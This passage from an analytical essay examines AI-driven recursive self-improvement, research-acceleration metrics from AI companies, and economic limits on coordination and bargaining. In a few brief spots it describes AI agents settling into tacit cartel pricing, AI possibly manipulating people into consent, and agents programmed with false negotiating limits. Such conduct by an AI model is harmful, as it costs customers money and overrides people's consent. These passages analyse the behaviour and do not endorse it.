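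Giving every car a perfect AI driver would not help, because each AI would still choose the short road for its passenger. Some system would have to send half the cars the long way and stop them from turning back. Commuters could take turns, like the fishers at Alanya, so that each averaged 45 minutes. But they would have to trust whoever ran the system and accept a slow journey on days when they could see a faster one.

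This example is a problem for the fourth assumption, since stupidity does not cause the jam. But intelligence can affect whether people consent. Most people in Stockholm opposed a congestion charge before the city tried one in 2006, and a narrow majority voted to keep it after seeing the results. AI that could predict such results convincingly might win people over sooner. It might also manipulate them into agreeing, which would clear the roads without their consent.

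Software can sometimes change the structure of a coordination problem, as Tennenholtz's programs do by letting players make promises that the other side can check. The sceptics are right that smarter players do not automatically solve such problems, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that better technology can never remove one.

### Markets that stop exploring

AI might even stop optimising long before it reaches any physical limit. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a paper in *Strategy Science*, models an industry in which every company lets its own AI agent choose its business model. Each agent has an enormous list of options, predicts how well they would do, picks the one that looks best and learns from what happens.

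In the paper's example, two companies sell the same product. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. Apart from some random noise in the price, one company's profits look like this:

| | Rival makes 22.5 units | Rival makes 30 units |
|---|---|---|
| Company makes 22.5 units | 1,013 | 844 |
| Company makes 30 units | 1,125 | 900 |

A third option, making 45 units, never pays as well as making 30. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so fully informed companies that chose only once would both make 30 units and earn 900. But the agents start with guesses. They expect a profit of 837 from making 22.5 units and 778 from making 30, so they both make 22.5. Each earns about 1,013, which reinforces that choice. Because they never try 30, they don't discover that one of them could earn 1,125 by switching to it while the other stayed at 22.5.

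This is a self-confirming equilibrium. Each agent does what is best according to its own predictions, and nothing it sees contradicts them, but its predictions about options it has never tried may be quite wrong. The companies earn cartel profits without having agreed to form a cartel, and their customers pay 55 instead of 40.

A human manager could break the pattern by adding a new business model to the list, but she may prefer not to. In the model, she gains from adding one only if she thinks the industry is more likely than not to settle back into its comfortable arrangement, and even then the gain must outweigh the disruption.

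The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The agents' predictions become accurate because the rules of the market never change and each agent starts with the correct theory among those it considers. Their mistakes persist because they learn only from options they have tried. The lists of options and outcomes are finite, and only people can add a business model. The agents plan a fixed number of periods ahead and do not communicate.

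The paper proves that such markets become stable, but not that they do so at high prices. If the agents had expected 850 from making 30 units, each would have made 30 and earned about 900. An agent that understood how output affects prices could also have worked out from a price of 55 that its rival was making 22.5 units, and that it would earn more by making 30. Most importantly for the technical loop, the agents never become better at inventing options. The model is a good reason to doubt that handing strategy to AI always leads to fiercer competition, but it is much weaker evidence about AI that improves itself.

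### Truth and confidence

Some of these objections, if correct, would make the full claim false. If every improvement in AI requires an experiment that nobody can speed up, the cycle of optimisation cannot keep accelerating. If solving a coordination problem requires people's consent, intelligence alone will not solve it. Physical limits are certain, but they rule out only endless growth.

Other objections give reasons to be less confident in the claim without showing that it is false. Chalmers's argument about Turing could fail and its conclusion could still be true. Thorstad says his reasons do not show that an explosion is physically impossible, only that its defenders must produce strong evidence for it.

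How much evidence the claim needs depends on how likely one thought it beforehand. Suppose that a new finding is twenty times as likely if an intelligence explosion is coming as if it is not. Someone who had put the chance of an explosion at 1 per cent should raise it to about 17 per cent, while someone who had put it at 20 per cent should raise it to about 83 per cent. Thorstad starts with a low probability because other kinds of research have slowed down. That slowdown is a sensible guide only if research by AI systems, which companies can copy, turns out to resemble research by people.

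Outsiders also can't see some of the best evidence. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated with substantial uncertainty that AI assistance caused most of a recent speed-up at the AI company Anthropic. Salvaggio points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful. This is a reason to be cautious about the estimate, but not to think it is too high. The same estimate helped persuade Patel, who argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that superintelligence will arrive by 2030.

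The disagreement between sceptics and believers may matter less for policy than for forecasting. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), an episode of Patel's podcast, the sceptic Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent. They agreed that either figure was high enough for the world to need a plan.

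## Does AI research speed itself up faster than it gets harder?

Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about which of two opposing effects is stronger. Better AI adds to the supply of researchers, but each discovery tends to make the next one harder to find. Economists combine these effects in a standard equation, which reduces the question to the size of one number.

### The growth exponent

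In 1995 the economist Charles Jones modelled how research raises the level of technology. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines what happens when researchers apply this model to AI. If *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the number of researchers, then

rate of improvement = δ × (*L* to the power λ) × (*A* to the power 1 − β).

The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If it is 0.75, researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and doubling their number makes progress only 68 per cent faster. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing by the same percentage every year. If it is 0.5, the percentage growth they produce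 falls by 29 per cent every time the technology doubles.

So with a fixed number of researchers, growth slows down whenever β is above 0. In Jones's model, a growing population makes up the difference. AI could do the same much faster, because more efficient AI amounts to a bigger research staff. Suppose AI does all the research, and let *A* be its efficiency, meaning how much work it gets out of each chip. A company with *C* chips then has a workforce of *L* = *C* × *A*. If the number of chips stays fixed, Jones's equation becomes

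rate of improvement = *k* × *A*ʳ, where *r* = 1 + λ − β.

When the growth exponent *r* is 1, efficiency grows by a constant percentage, like money in a savings account. The percentage keeps rising if *r* is above 1 and keeps falling if it is below 1. *r* is above 1 when λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, for example, *r* is 1.25. When efficiency doubles, the larger AI workforce speeds up research by 68 per cent, but ideas also get harder to find, which cuts that new speed by 29 per cent. The percentage growth rate ends up 19 per cent higher than before.

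Ord credits this use of the model to Davidson and colleagues (2026). He notes that it describes an explosion in the amount of labour, since the AI workers become cheaper to run but no cleverer. He considers it something of a lower bound, because the workers could also try to build more intelligent successors.

Small differences in *r* have large effects. In the table, capability starts at 1 and *k* is 1 a year. The last two columns show the leader's capability divided by that of a rival who follows the same path three months behind.

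| *r* | Capability after 5 years | Capability after 9 years | Value of the lead at year 5 | Value of the lead at year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 58 | 613 | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 148 | 8,103 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 1.1 | 1,024 | 10 billion | 1.6 | 9.3 |

For anyone who fears a singleton, the leader's relative advantage matters more than the totals. With a three-month lead, the ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's slowly shrinks at *r* = 0.9 and stays constant at *r* = 1. At *r* = 1.1 the ratio keeps growing, and the leader's capability in the equation becomes infinite at year ten. These figures assume that both sides have the same number of chips and that nothing leaks between them.

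### How long each round takes

The equation gives infinity at year ten partly because it treats improvement as continuous. But developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time and shows that it changes what the equation can predict.

In an extreme case, with *r* = 2 and a starting capability of 1, capability reaches infinity after one year if improvement is continuous. If the system instead improves once a year, adding the square of its current capability each time, it reaches 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. This growth is faster than any exponential, but capability is finite at every date, because a finite number of finite steps cannot add up to infinity.

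Capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit. Generation times of one year, half a year, a quarter and so on add up to two years, but the sum of one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on grows without limit. Ord proves that the improvement per round matters little, because adding one unit of capability in each of infinitely many rounds is enough to reach infinity.

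His example comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AIs taking over the work of making computers faster. Suppose their first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on, with speed growing without bound as year four approaches. But if factories need at least three months to make new chips, no doubling can take less than that. The doublings then finish at years 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and 4, so by year four computers are only 32 times as fast as at the start.

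The three-month floor also limits how far a leader can pull ahead. A rival three months behind stays one doubling behind for as long as the pattern lasts, whereas without the floor the gap would grow without limit as year four approached.

Ord thinks some kind of floor is very likely. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes it capable. Training a new model takes months, and developing a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up while AI replaced slower human work, settle at a much faster exponential rate and finally level off. That could still be dangerous, because even a tenfold speed-up in research would leave society to cope with a decade of progress every year.

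### What past progress implies

Researchers have better evidence for the ratio of λ to β than for either one separately. When research effort grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows λ/β times as fast, because the extra effort then offsets the growing difficulty. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes estimating the ratio by dividing the growth rate of technology by that of research effort. If the ratio is above 1, so is *r*.

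They collect several estimates of how fast AI methods have improved, which researchers measure by how much less computing power it takes to reach the same level of ability. They also cite estimates that the staff of leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the number of chips 3.3-fold. Salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff grew 2.5-fold and chips count for the other two-thirds, research effort grew about threefold a year. That gives the following ratios:

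| Estimate of progress | Yearly gain in efficiency | λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| Matching GPT-2, a language model from 2019 | 2.5-fold | 0.85 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), first stage of training | 3-fold | 1.00 |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025), all stages | 3.5-fold | 1.14 |
| Ho (2026), all stages | 10-fold | 2.09 |

So the evidence is consistent with anything from growth that dies out to growth well past the threshold. Most of this range comes from disagreement about how fast methods have improved, and the computing power behind models released since 2024 is especially uncertain. The calculations also assume that all chips are used for research. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier work, including Eth and Davidson (2025), which found that past software gains were not enough to sustain an acceleration without further feedback, such as AI doing the research. In Jones's model, this means β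 is above 0 in software too.

A ratio above 1 would guarantee acceleration only if AI did all the research and had all the chips it needed. People still do much of the research. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its report *Research acceleration* (September 2026).

Cunningham and colleagues study how much research productivity rises with each point AI gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of capability that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. They calculate that an acceleration could sustain itself if each point made research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that each point has raised productivity by about 9 per cent since coding agents, which write and run code on their own, came into use.

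On these figures, the loop has roughly 60 per cent of the strength it needs to sustain itself, which is much closer to the threshold than Naam's estimate. A loop below the threshold still amplifies other gains. Suppose hiring and new chips alone would make AI 10 per cent more efficient. The better AI then adds about 6 per cent, that gain adds another 3 or 4, and so on until the total reaches about 24 per cent. At 15 per cent a point, each gain would produce another of equal size, and the total would keep growing.

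The 9 per cent figure is a rough calculation based on engineers' own impressions, and Cunningham and colleagues say there is ample evidence that it has been rising. So their best answer is that AI research does not yet speed itself up faster than it gets harder, but could before long.

They also warn that any acceleration might be narrow. AI could become extremely good at making training cheaper while improving slowly at tasks with no clear measure of success. Or it might speed up only some parts of the research. For example, if a program already gets half of what is possible out of a chip, AI can at most double its speed. Research would then speed up for a while and slow down again, limited by the parts AI had not improved.

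### Is computing power the bottleneck?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of its models. If the number of chips is fixed, a larger AI workforce has fewer chips for each researcher.

The need for computing power can reverse the answer even if nobody disputes λ or β. Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, so *r* is 1.2 and growth accelerates. If labour makes up one-third of research effort and computing power the other two-thirds, doubling labour alone raises research effort by only 26 per cent. That cuts the effective λ to 0.27 and *r* to 0.67, so growth slows down. If every researcher needs a chip of their own, extra AI labour adds nothing once all the chips are in use.

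More efficient methods might get round this by letting researchers run more experiments on the same chips. In the same example, if doubling *A* also halved the chips each experiment needed, the company could run twice as many experiments and *r* would return to 1.2. But some ideas work only in large models, and testing them there takes many chips. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that methods improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If so, part of the past improvement depended on using ever more chips and would not continue without them.

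A company could also use the money it earns from better AI to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate economic loop, which could sustain an acceleration even if the purely technical one could not. The economic loop is likely to be slower because customers have to adopt the AI and manufacturers have to build factories and power stations.

There is little direct evidence on how easily AI labour can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this from changes in the relative price of researchers and chips, but their results were inconclusive. OpenAI's September report contains a small natural experiment. In August, the company put new security restrictions on Astra, its most capable model at the time. Over the next week, the computing power that researchers used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but increased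 use on other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop. The researchers had other uses ready for the chips, as one would expect if chips were scarce, but this doesn't show how much faster research would go with more chips.

### What the companies have measured

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which uses the company's own records to show how AI is speeding up its work. By May, Anthropic's AI system Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

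In March, the company also asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its best model than they would with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic thinks was somewhat too high. Even if labour did increase fourfold, research would not go four times as fast if chips were a bottleneck. If labour made up a third of research effort, as in the earlier example, effort would rise by 59 per cent.

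Anthropic also tests each new model by giving it the same code, which trains a small AI, and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. This is impressive progress on a task with a fixed goal and a clear score, but it does not mean that Claude could make training Anthropic's own models 52 times cheaper, because engineers have presumably already removed most of the waste there.

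Claude has also had some success with a more open problem. Anthropic asked whether a weak AI could supervise a stronger one. It scored each attempt by how much it closed the gap between the weak AI's performance and the best the strong one could achieve. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

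To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and showed Claude the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which was given the outcome of the session, then judged whether the model or the person had suggested the better next step. Anthropic's best model was judged to have suggested the better step 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when the person had done badly, a score above 50 per cent does not show that Claude is the better researcher. The improvement between models is more informative, as long as the judge was not just favouring answers that resembled its own.

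OpenAI reported in September that its researchers' AI agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days in mid-August for every day a person worked. Before June, the agents had run for less time than people worked. OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the figure as days of research output. An agent that worked for eight hours and failed would still add a full day.

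In August, the average number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its supply of computing power had also grown greatly, so AI agents may account for only part of the increase. People stepped in at least once during more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Planning what to research made up a tiny share of the agents' work.

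The company published a second report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. By then, agents were completing 46 per cent of the research tasks people gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks checking on training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Such unevenness could produce a growth spurt instead of a lasting acceleration.

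Success rates can also mislead because researchers choose which tasks to give agents. The rates would understate progress if researchers assigned harder work as the agents improved, and overstate it if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

### A test of research taste

Lambert expects human intuition to be the last bottleneck, but none of the company figures compares AI's intuition with that of experts under equal conditions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closer, using eight research tasks that include selecting training data and adjusting finished models. The AI being tested chooses the experiments and draws conclusions from them, while a separate AI, the same one in every test, writes and runs the code. This prevents programming skill from hiding poor judgement.

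Each attempt can use one high-end chip for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, gave them the same budget and the same coding assistant, and compared AIs with the best human attempt at each task. An AI that matches that attempt's final score in 20 hours instead of 40 gets a multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average multiplier of 2.3 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. If the multiplier reflects real research, better models would ease the computing bottleneck, because an AI that chooses experiments twice as well gets as much out of its chips as a company would by running each experiment twice as fast.

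But the models' final scores relative to the experts' doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no acceleration. The two measures can differ widely because progress on a task usually slows down towards the end. Suppose an expert gains 20 points each time the hours double, from 0 points at an hour and a quarter to 100 points at 40 hours. A model that scores 20 per cent more at every stage finishes with 120 points and passes 100 after about 22 hours. Its final score is 1.2 times the expert's, but measured by computing time it is 1.8 times as good. The multiplier can therefore exaggerate a small advantage, though this does not explain why its growth sped up last December.

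The tasks were also easier to score than most real research. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule from two of the models, and the models' multipliers fell by roughly half. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts never had to work without the rule. The experts also first checked how much results varied from run to run and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

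None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a new invention. The experts' solutions contained none either, so this does not show that people have an advantage. It does leave open whether AI could keep improving once it had used up the ideas already in the literature. The test also did not include choosing which problem to work on.

Some features of the test make AI look worse than it is. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, and the model would probably have done better with a larger budget.

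Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their results to two forecasting models. In one, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, better research judgement alone leads to self-sustaining acceleration in 51 per cent of simulations. With the trend from *TasteVal*, this rises to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent trend will continue and that judgement in real research improves as fast as it did on eight small tasks.

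Cunningham and colleagues, who built the other model, had left research judgement out of their estimate. With it included, the loop could sustain itself under most of their assumptions if AI did all the research. If a third of the research budget still went to people, the loop could sustain itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30 per cent of the budget. It therefore could not sustain itself at companies that still spend a third of the budget on salaries and most of the rest on experiments.

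### More code, few more products

Studies of ordinary software suggest that much of a gain in coding activity can be lost before it reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity to as much as 2.8 times its previous level, but software releases to only 1.3 times. If Anthropic's eightfold increase in code had the same diminishing returns, the company would achieve about 1.7 times as much as before.

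That comparison is only a rough guide, because AI research differs from ordinary software development in ways that could raise or lower the figure. A better training method can be valuable even if it takes only a few lines of code, and a research company can use it without waiting for customers. But AI research can require buying weeks of computing time first, which releasing an app does not. The study gives strong reason not to measure progress by the amount of code, but weaker reason to think that AI has barely sped up research.

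### What would measure the exponent

The growth exponent describes how the speed of improvement changes as capability rises. To measure it, one would compare the speed at two levels of capability with everything else held constant:

*r* = log(new speed ÷ old speed) ÷ log(new capability ÷ old capability).

Suppose that a company's AI becomes twice as capable and then improves 2.2 times as fast as before, while the company increases its staff and chips by half. If λ is 0.7, the extra staff and chips alone would have made research 1.33 times as fast, which leaves a factor of 1.66 for the better AI. The true *r* is then 0.73, and progress would slow down if the company stopped adding staff and chips. Ignoring their growth would give an *r* of 1.14 and wrongly suggest that progress would keep accelerating without it.

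No published figure allows this calculation. Lines of code, running time and spending on agents measure what goes into research. A claim that people produce four times as much gives the speed-up at one moment, and a constant fourfold speed-up would multiply *k* without changing *r*. The *TasteVal* trend shows how judgement changed over time, but staff, chips and training data also grew over those months. Even an accurate measure of speed would depend on the scale used for capability, as progress in chess does.

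Scores on some scales can even reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. Anthropic cites METR's finding that the length of task AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. Ord compares this measure to the average time between a machine's mistakes. A machine that errs once in a hundred tasks, then once in a thousand, then once in ten thousand improves its score tenfold each time. If it stopped making mistakes, its score would be infinite, but it would be no better at anything outside those tasks.

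Companies could publish much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report how much their methods improve each year, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Ord would add the generation time, especially for the main stages of training. A company could learn still more by giving similar teams the same computing power but different generations of AI, then comparing how much each team improves a model.

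The measurements would have to be very precise. When capability doubles, the speed of improvement rises 1.87-fold if *r* is 0.9 and 2.14-fold if it is 1.1. These differ by only 15 per cent, while the estimates of past progress in the earlier table range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. Over ten doublings the difference would grow to a factor of four, which would be much easier to detect, but by then AI would be about a thousand times as capable as when the measurements began.

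*r* can also change. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can prove that an explosion is under way, because a bottleneck may appear later or a slow patch may end. He therefore suggests also watching how the estimate changes and how much shorter the generation time could become. A company that found *r* to be 1.1 this year would still need to check whether its next model could be ready in less time than the last one.

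## Do the obstacles to agreement fall as AI becomes more capable?

Even if AI research kept speeding itself up, the farmers on the polluted lake would still have to agree on a pact and keep it. AI already makes it cheaper to negotiate and draft agreements. But economists have proved that some obstacles to agreement remain even when everyone reasons perfectly and bargaining costs nothing. Better negotiating skills cannot remove these obstacles, so AI can help with them only by changing one of the conditions the proofs assume.

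### The price of honesty

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), Myerson and Satterthwaite studied a seller and a buyer bargaining over one object. Only the seller knows his cost, the lowest price he would accept, and only the buyer knows her value, the most she would pay. If the possible ranges of cost and value overlap, no bargaining procedure can produce a sale every time the value exceeds the cost, unless an outsider puts in money or one trader must take part at an expected loss.

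In the standard example, the seller's cost and the buyer's value are independent and equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The best possible procedure then produces a sale only if the value exceeds the cost by at least $25. In one such procedure, both traders secretly name a price and, if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. Rational traders exaggerate, so a seller with cost *c* asks for ⅔*c* + $25 and a buyer with value *v* offers ⅔*v* + $8.33. If the cost is $40 and the value is $60, the seller asks for $51.67, the buyer offers $48.33, and they lose a deal worth $20. If the value is $70 instead, the buyer offers $55 and they trade at $53.33.

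The traders miss 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales, but these are the ones with the least to gain, so the traders still get 84 per cent of the total possible gain, an average of $14.06 per meeting out of $16.67. Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, point out that a much simpler rule does nearly as well. If an outsider sets the price at $50 and each trader says yes or no, they get 75 per cent of the possible gain and neither has any reason to lie. The losses also disappear as the number of buyers and sellers grows. So private information is a modest problem in an ordinary market, and better bargaining software could add little there.

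A subsidy could remove the incentive to lie. If the buyer pays the seller's reported cost and the seller receives the buyer's reported value, neither can get a better price by lying, because each one's price depends only on the other's report. But if the cost is $40 and the value is $60, someone has to supply the $20 difference. The average subsidy is $16.67 per meeting, as much as the traders gain from trading, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no smaller one would be enough.

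AI could help by making some private information verifiable. An auditing system might confirm a factory's fuel bills without showing them to its customers. The system would not need to establish exact figures. If everyone knew that the buyer would pay at least $60 and the seller would accept $50, a price of $55 would always work. But AI can't stop people from gaining by exaggerating what nobody can check, such as how much a neighbour minds noise. Letting the other side read a negotiating agent's code doesn't solve this, because the agent's owner can write a false limit into it.

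Owners may even have more reason to do so. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey of open questions for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) recall an old finding that people can gain by sending a negotiator who is less eager for a deal than they are. Human negotiators come with their own preferences, but owners could choose an AI agent's preferences. But if two owners dividing $100 both order their agents to accept no less than $60, they get nothing.

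### Why stay for the meeting?

Coase's argument assumes that everyone affected takes part in the bargaining. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, object that if bargaining is truly voluntary, people can choose to stay out and may still benefit from whatever the others pay for.

Suppose that signing a filter pact costs the farmers nothing, that everyone knows everyone's earnings, and that a court fines any signer who cheats. If *m* of the 1,000 farms sign and filter, each signer earns *m* − 300 dollars a month and each outsider earns *m*. The smallest worthwhile pact has 301 farms, which earn $1 each instead of nothing. The 699 outsiders earn $301 each, and none of them wants to join, since joining would cut its earnings to $2. No signer wants to leave either, because the other 300 would then gain nothing by filtering and would stop. The whole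 lake earns $210,700 a month, 30 per cent of what it would earn if every farm filtered.

Suppose instead that just taking part in the talks costs each farmer more than $1 a month, whether or not they reach a pact. Even this partial solution collapses, because a farmer gains from taking part only when exactly 300 others also do, and the gain is just $1. Dixit and Olson found a similar weakness in their own model, where full efficiency was possible but even very small transaction costs prevented it. Cheap AI negotiators would therefore make a real difference, but on the lake they would preserve only the 30 per cent solution.

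Ricón's contract takes effect only if everyone signs, but this makes each signature decisive only if the farmers can bind themselves never to sign a smaller pact. Otherwise, if one farmer refuses, the other 999 can still earn $699 each by signing a new pact without him. He knows this, so he has no reason to believe their threat to leave the lake dirty. A program that holds their deposits and that nobody can rewrite might bind them. But the holdout's agent could use the same technology first to bind itself never to sign anything.

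Dixit and Olson's remedy is a form of coercion. AI could make compulsory membership cheaper to administer, for example by checking every filter. It can't stop clean water from reaching the farmers who didn't pay for it.

The problem can persist even if people can shut out anyone who refuses to pay, as Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) show in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*. Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, and a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together, each gains 8. Suppose instead that the first family refuses to discuss it until the second has bought a cable, and then pays half of what access is worth to it. The second family buys the poor cable, because it gains 5 from that one (20 − 25 + 10) and only 4 from the good one (24 − 32 + 12). The first family gains 10, which is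 more than the 8 it would have gained by sharing the good cable.

Ellingsen and Paltseva had in mind a real island near Stockholm, where one of them used to rent a summer house whose owner did not want to help pay for a neighbour's electricity. Refusing to talk works only if the neighbour believes the refusal. A person may eventually answer the door, but an owner can program an AI agent to ignore every message until the cable is in place, so AI could strengthen this obstacle to agreement.

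### More people, more silence

Having more participants helps in a market, because a buyer who meets a stubborn seller can try another, but it makes agreement harder when everyone has to agree. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) considered groups that must approve a project unanimously when each member's value for it is private and independent of the others'. They proved under very mild conditions that the chance of approving a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the group grows.

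Suppose a flood barrier costs $40 per household. Each household values it at either $100 or $30, with equal probability, and nobody else can tell which. In a group of two, three or four households, the barrier is worth building if at least one values it at $100. A household that values it at $30 will pay $30 if the barrier goes ahead. One that values it at $100 is tempted to claim $30 too, and its only reason to tell the truth is that lying might stop the barrier from being built.

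In a group of two, a $100 household that lies has a 50 per cent chance of getting the barrier for $30, which is worth $35 on average. It will tell the truth only if that leaves it at least as well off, so it will pay at most $65. As the group grows, the lie becomes safer:

| Households | Chance that the barrier goes ahead despite the lie | Most a $100 household will pay | Average collected per household | Average cost per household |
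|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | $65 | $40 | $30 |
| 3 | 75% | $47.50 | $35 | $35 |
| 4 | 88% | $38.75 | $32.50 | $37.50 |
| Very many | nearly 100% | about $30 | about $30 | about $40 |

The averages include cases where nobody values the barrier at $100 and the group doesn't build it. With four households, the group is already short by $5 per household.

*The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) extended the result to groups whose members know much about their neighbours but little about people further away. As long as the procedure treats everyone alike, a large group must either leave things almost as they are or force a loss on some of its members. Lehrer and Neeman cite American oil fields, where owners who drill into the same field generally agree that they would do better to run it jointly. In 1975, more than a century after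 the first oil discovery in the United States, owners had still not fully combined their operations in as many as 60 per cent of the fields in Oklahoma and 80 per cent of those in Texas.

This counts against Krier's hope that 10,000 residents could form a bloc almost instantly, but AI might help overcome the problem. Other economists had shown that if people's values are even slightly related, a mediator can make them honest by tying each person's payment to what the others report. A householder who claims to be safe from floods while the whole street reports heavy damage would lose money. Lehrer and Neeman doubt that this could work in a large group, partly because someone would have to track how each member's values relate to every other member's. A computer could do this for the roughly 50 million pairs among 10,000 residents without much difficulty.

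The mediator would also have to know what people believe about one another, and residents would have to accept bets that might cost them a lot. More simply, AI could estimate each house's flood damage from public maps, so that the value was no longer private. With either method, one person's honest answer would still hardly affect a large group's decision, so people would need some other reason to answer honestly when nobody can check.

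Compulsion also works. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe an earlier scheme that gets honest answers and efficient results without a subsidy, as long as people who expect to lose can't walk away. Similarly, a government can build a flood barrier with tax money without everyone's consent, but some people pay more than the barrier is worth to them.

### Finding an equilibrium

Another kind of limit is computational. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, proved that finding a Nash equilibrium, even with only two players, is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. Every problem in this class has a solution, but no known method always finds it quickly, and most experts doubt that such a method exists. They also proved that computing equilibrium prices in a standard model of a market economy is at least as hard.

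Good equilibria can be even harder to find. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* proves that just deciding whether a game has one is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a huge range of notoriously hard problems. *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (2015) considers a looser arrangement, in which everyone agrees in advance to follow a mediator's recommendations because nobody expects to gain by ignoring them. In large games, it can be hard to find even one such arrangement that is better than the worst.

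More computing power helps little with the hardest cases. If the work doubles with every extra option, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more options in the same time. AI might find better methods, but if the standard conjectures in the field are true, none of them will be fast in every case.

These theorems are about the worst cases, though, and many real problems have a structure that makes them easy. A thousand farms that can each filter or not have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of choices, too many to list. But earnings on the lake depend only on how many farms filter, which leaves 1,001 cases to check. The 2015 paper also gives an efficient way to find nearly the best arrangement in games where only the total of everyone's choices matters.

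*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues that anyone who cites the existence of equilibria in a debate about free markets should also consider how hard those equilibria are to find. It accepts that people can debate how often this hardness matters in practice.

The theorems matter less for coordination problems than they may seem to. An agreement only has to improve on what people have now, so nobody has to prove that it is the best one possible. If a court or a program can enforce it, it also doesn't have to be an equilibrium of the original game. Being able to calculate the outcome easily doesn't solve the problem either, because the farmers can already see that everyone will pollute and still can't prevent it.

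### The lake, with AI fishers

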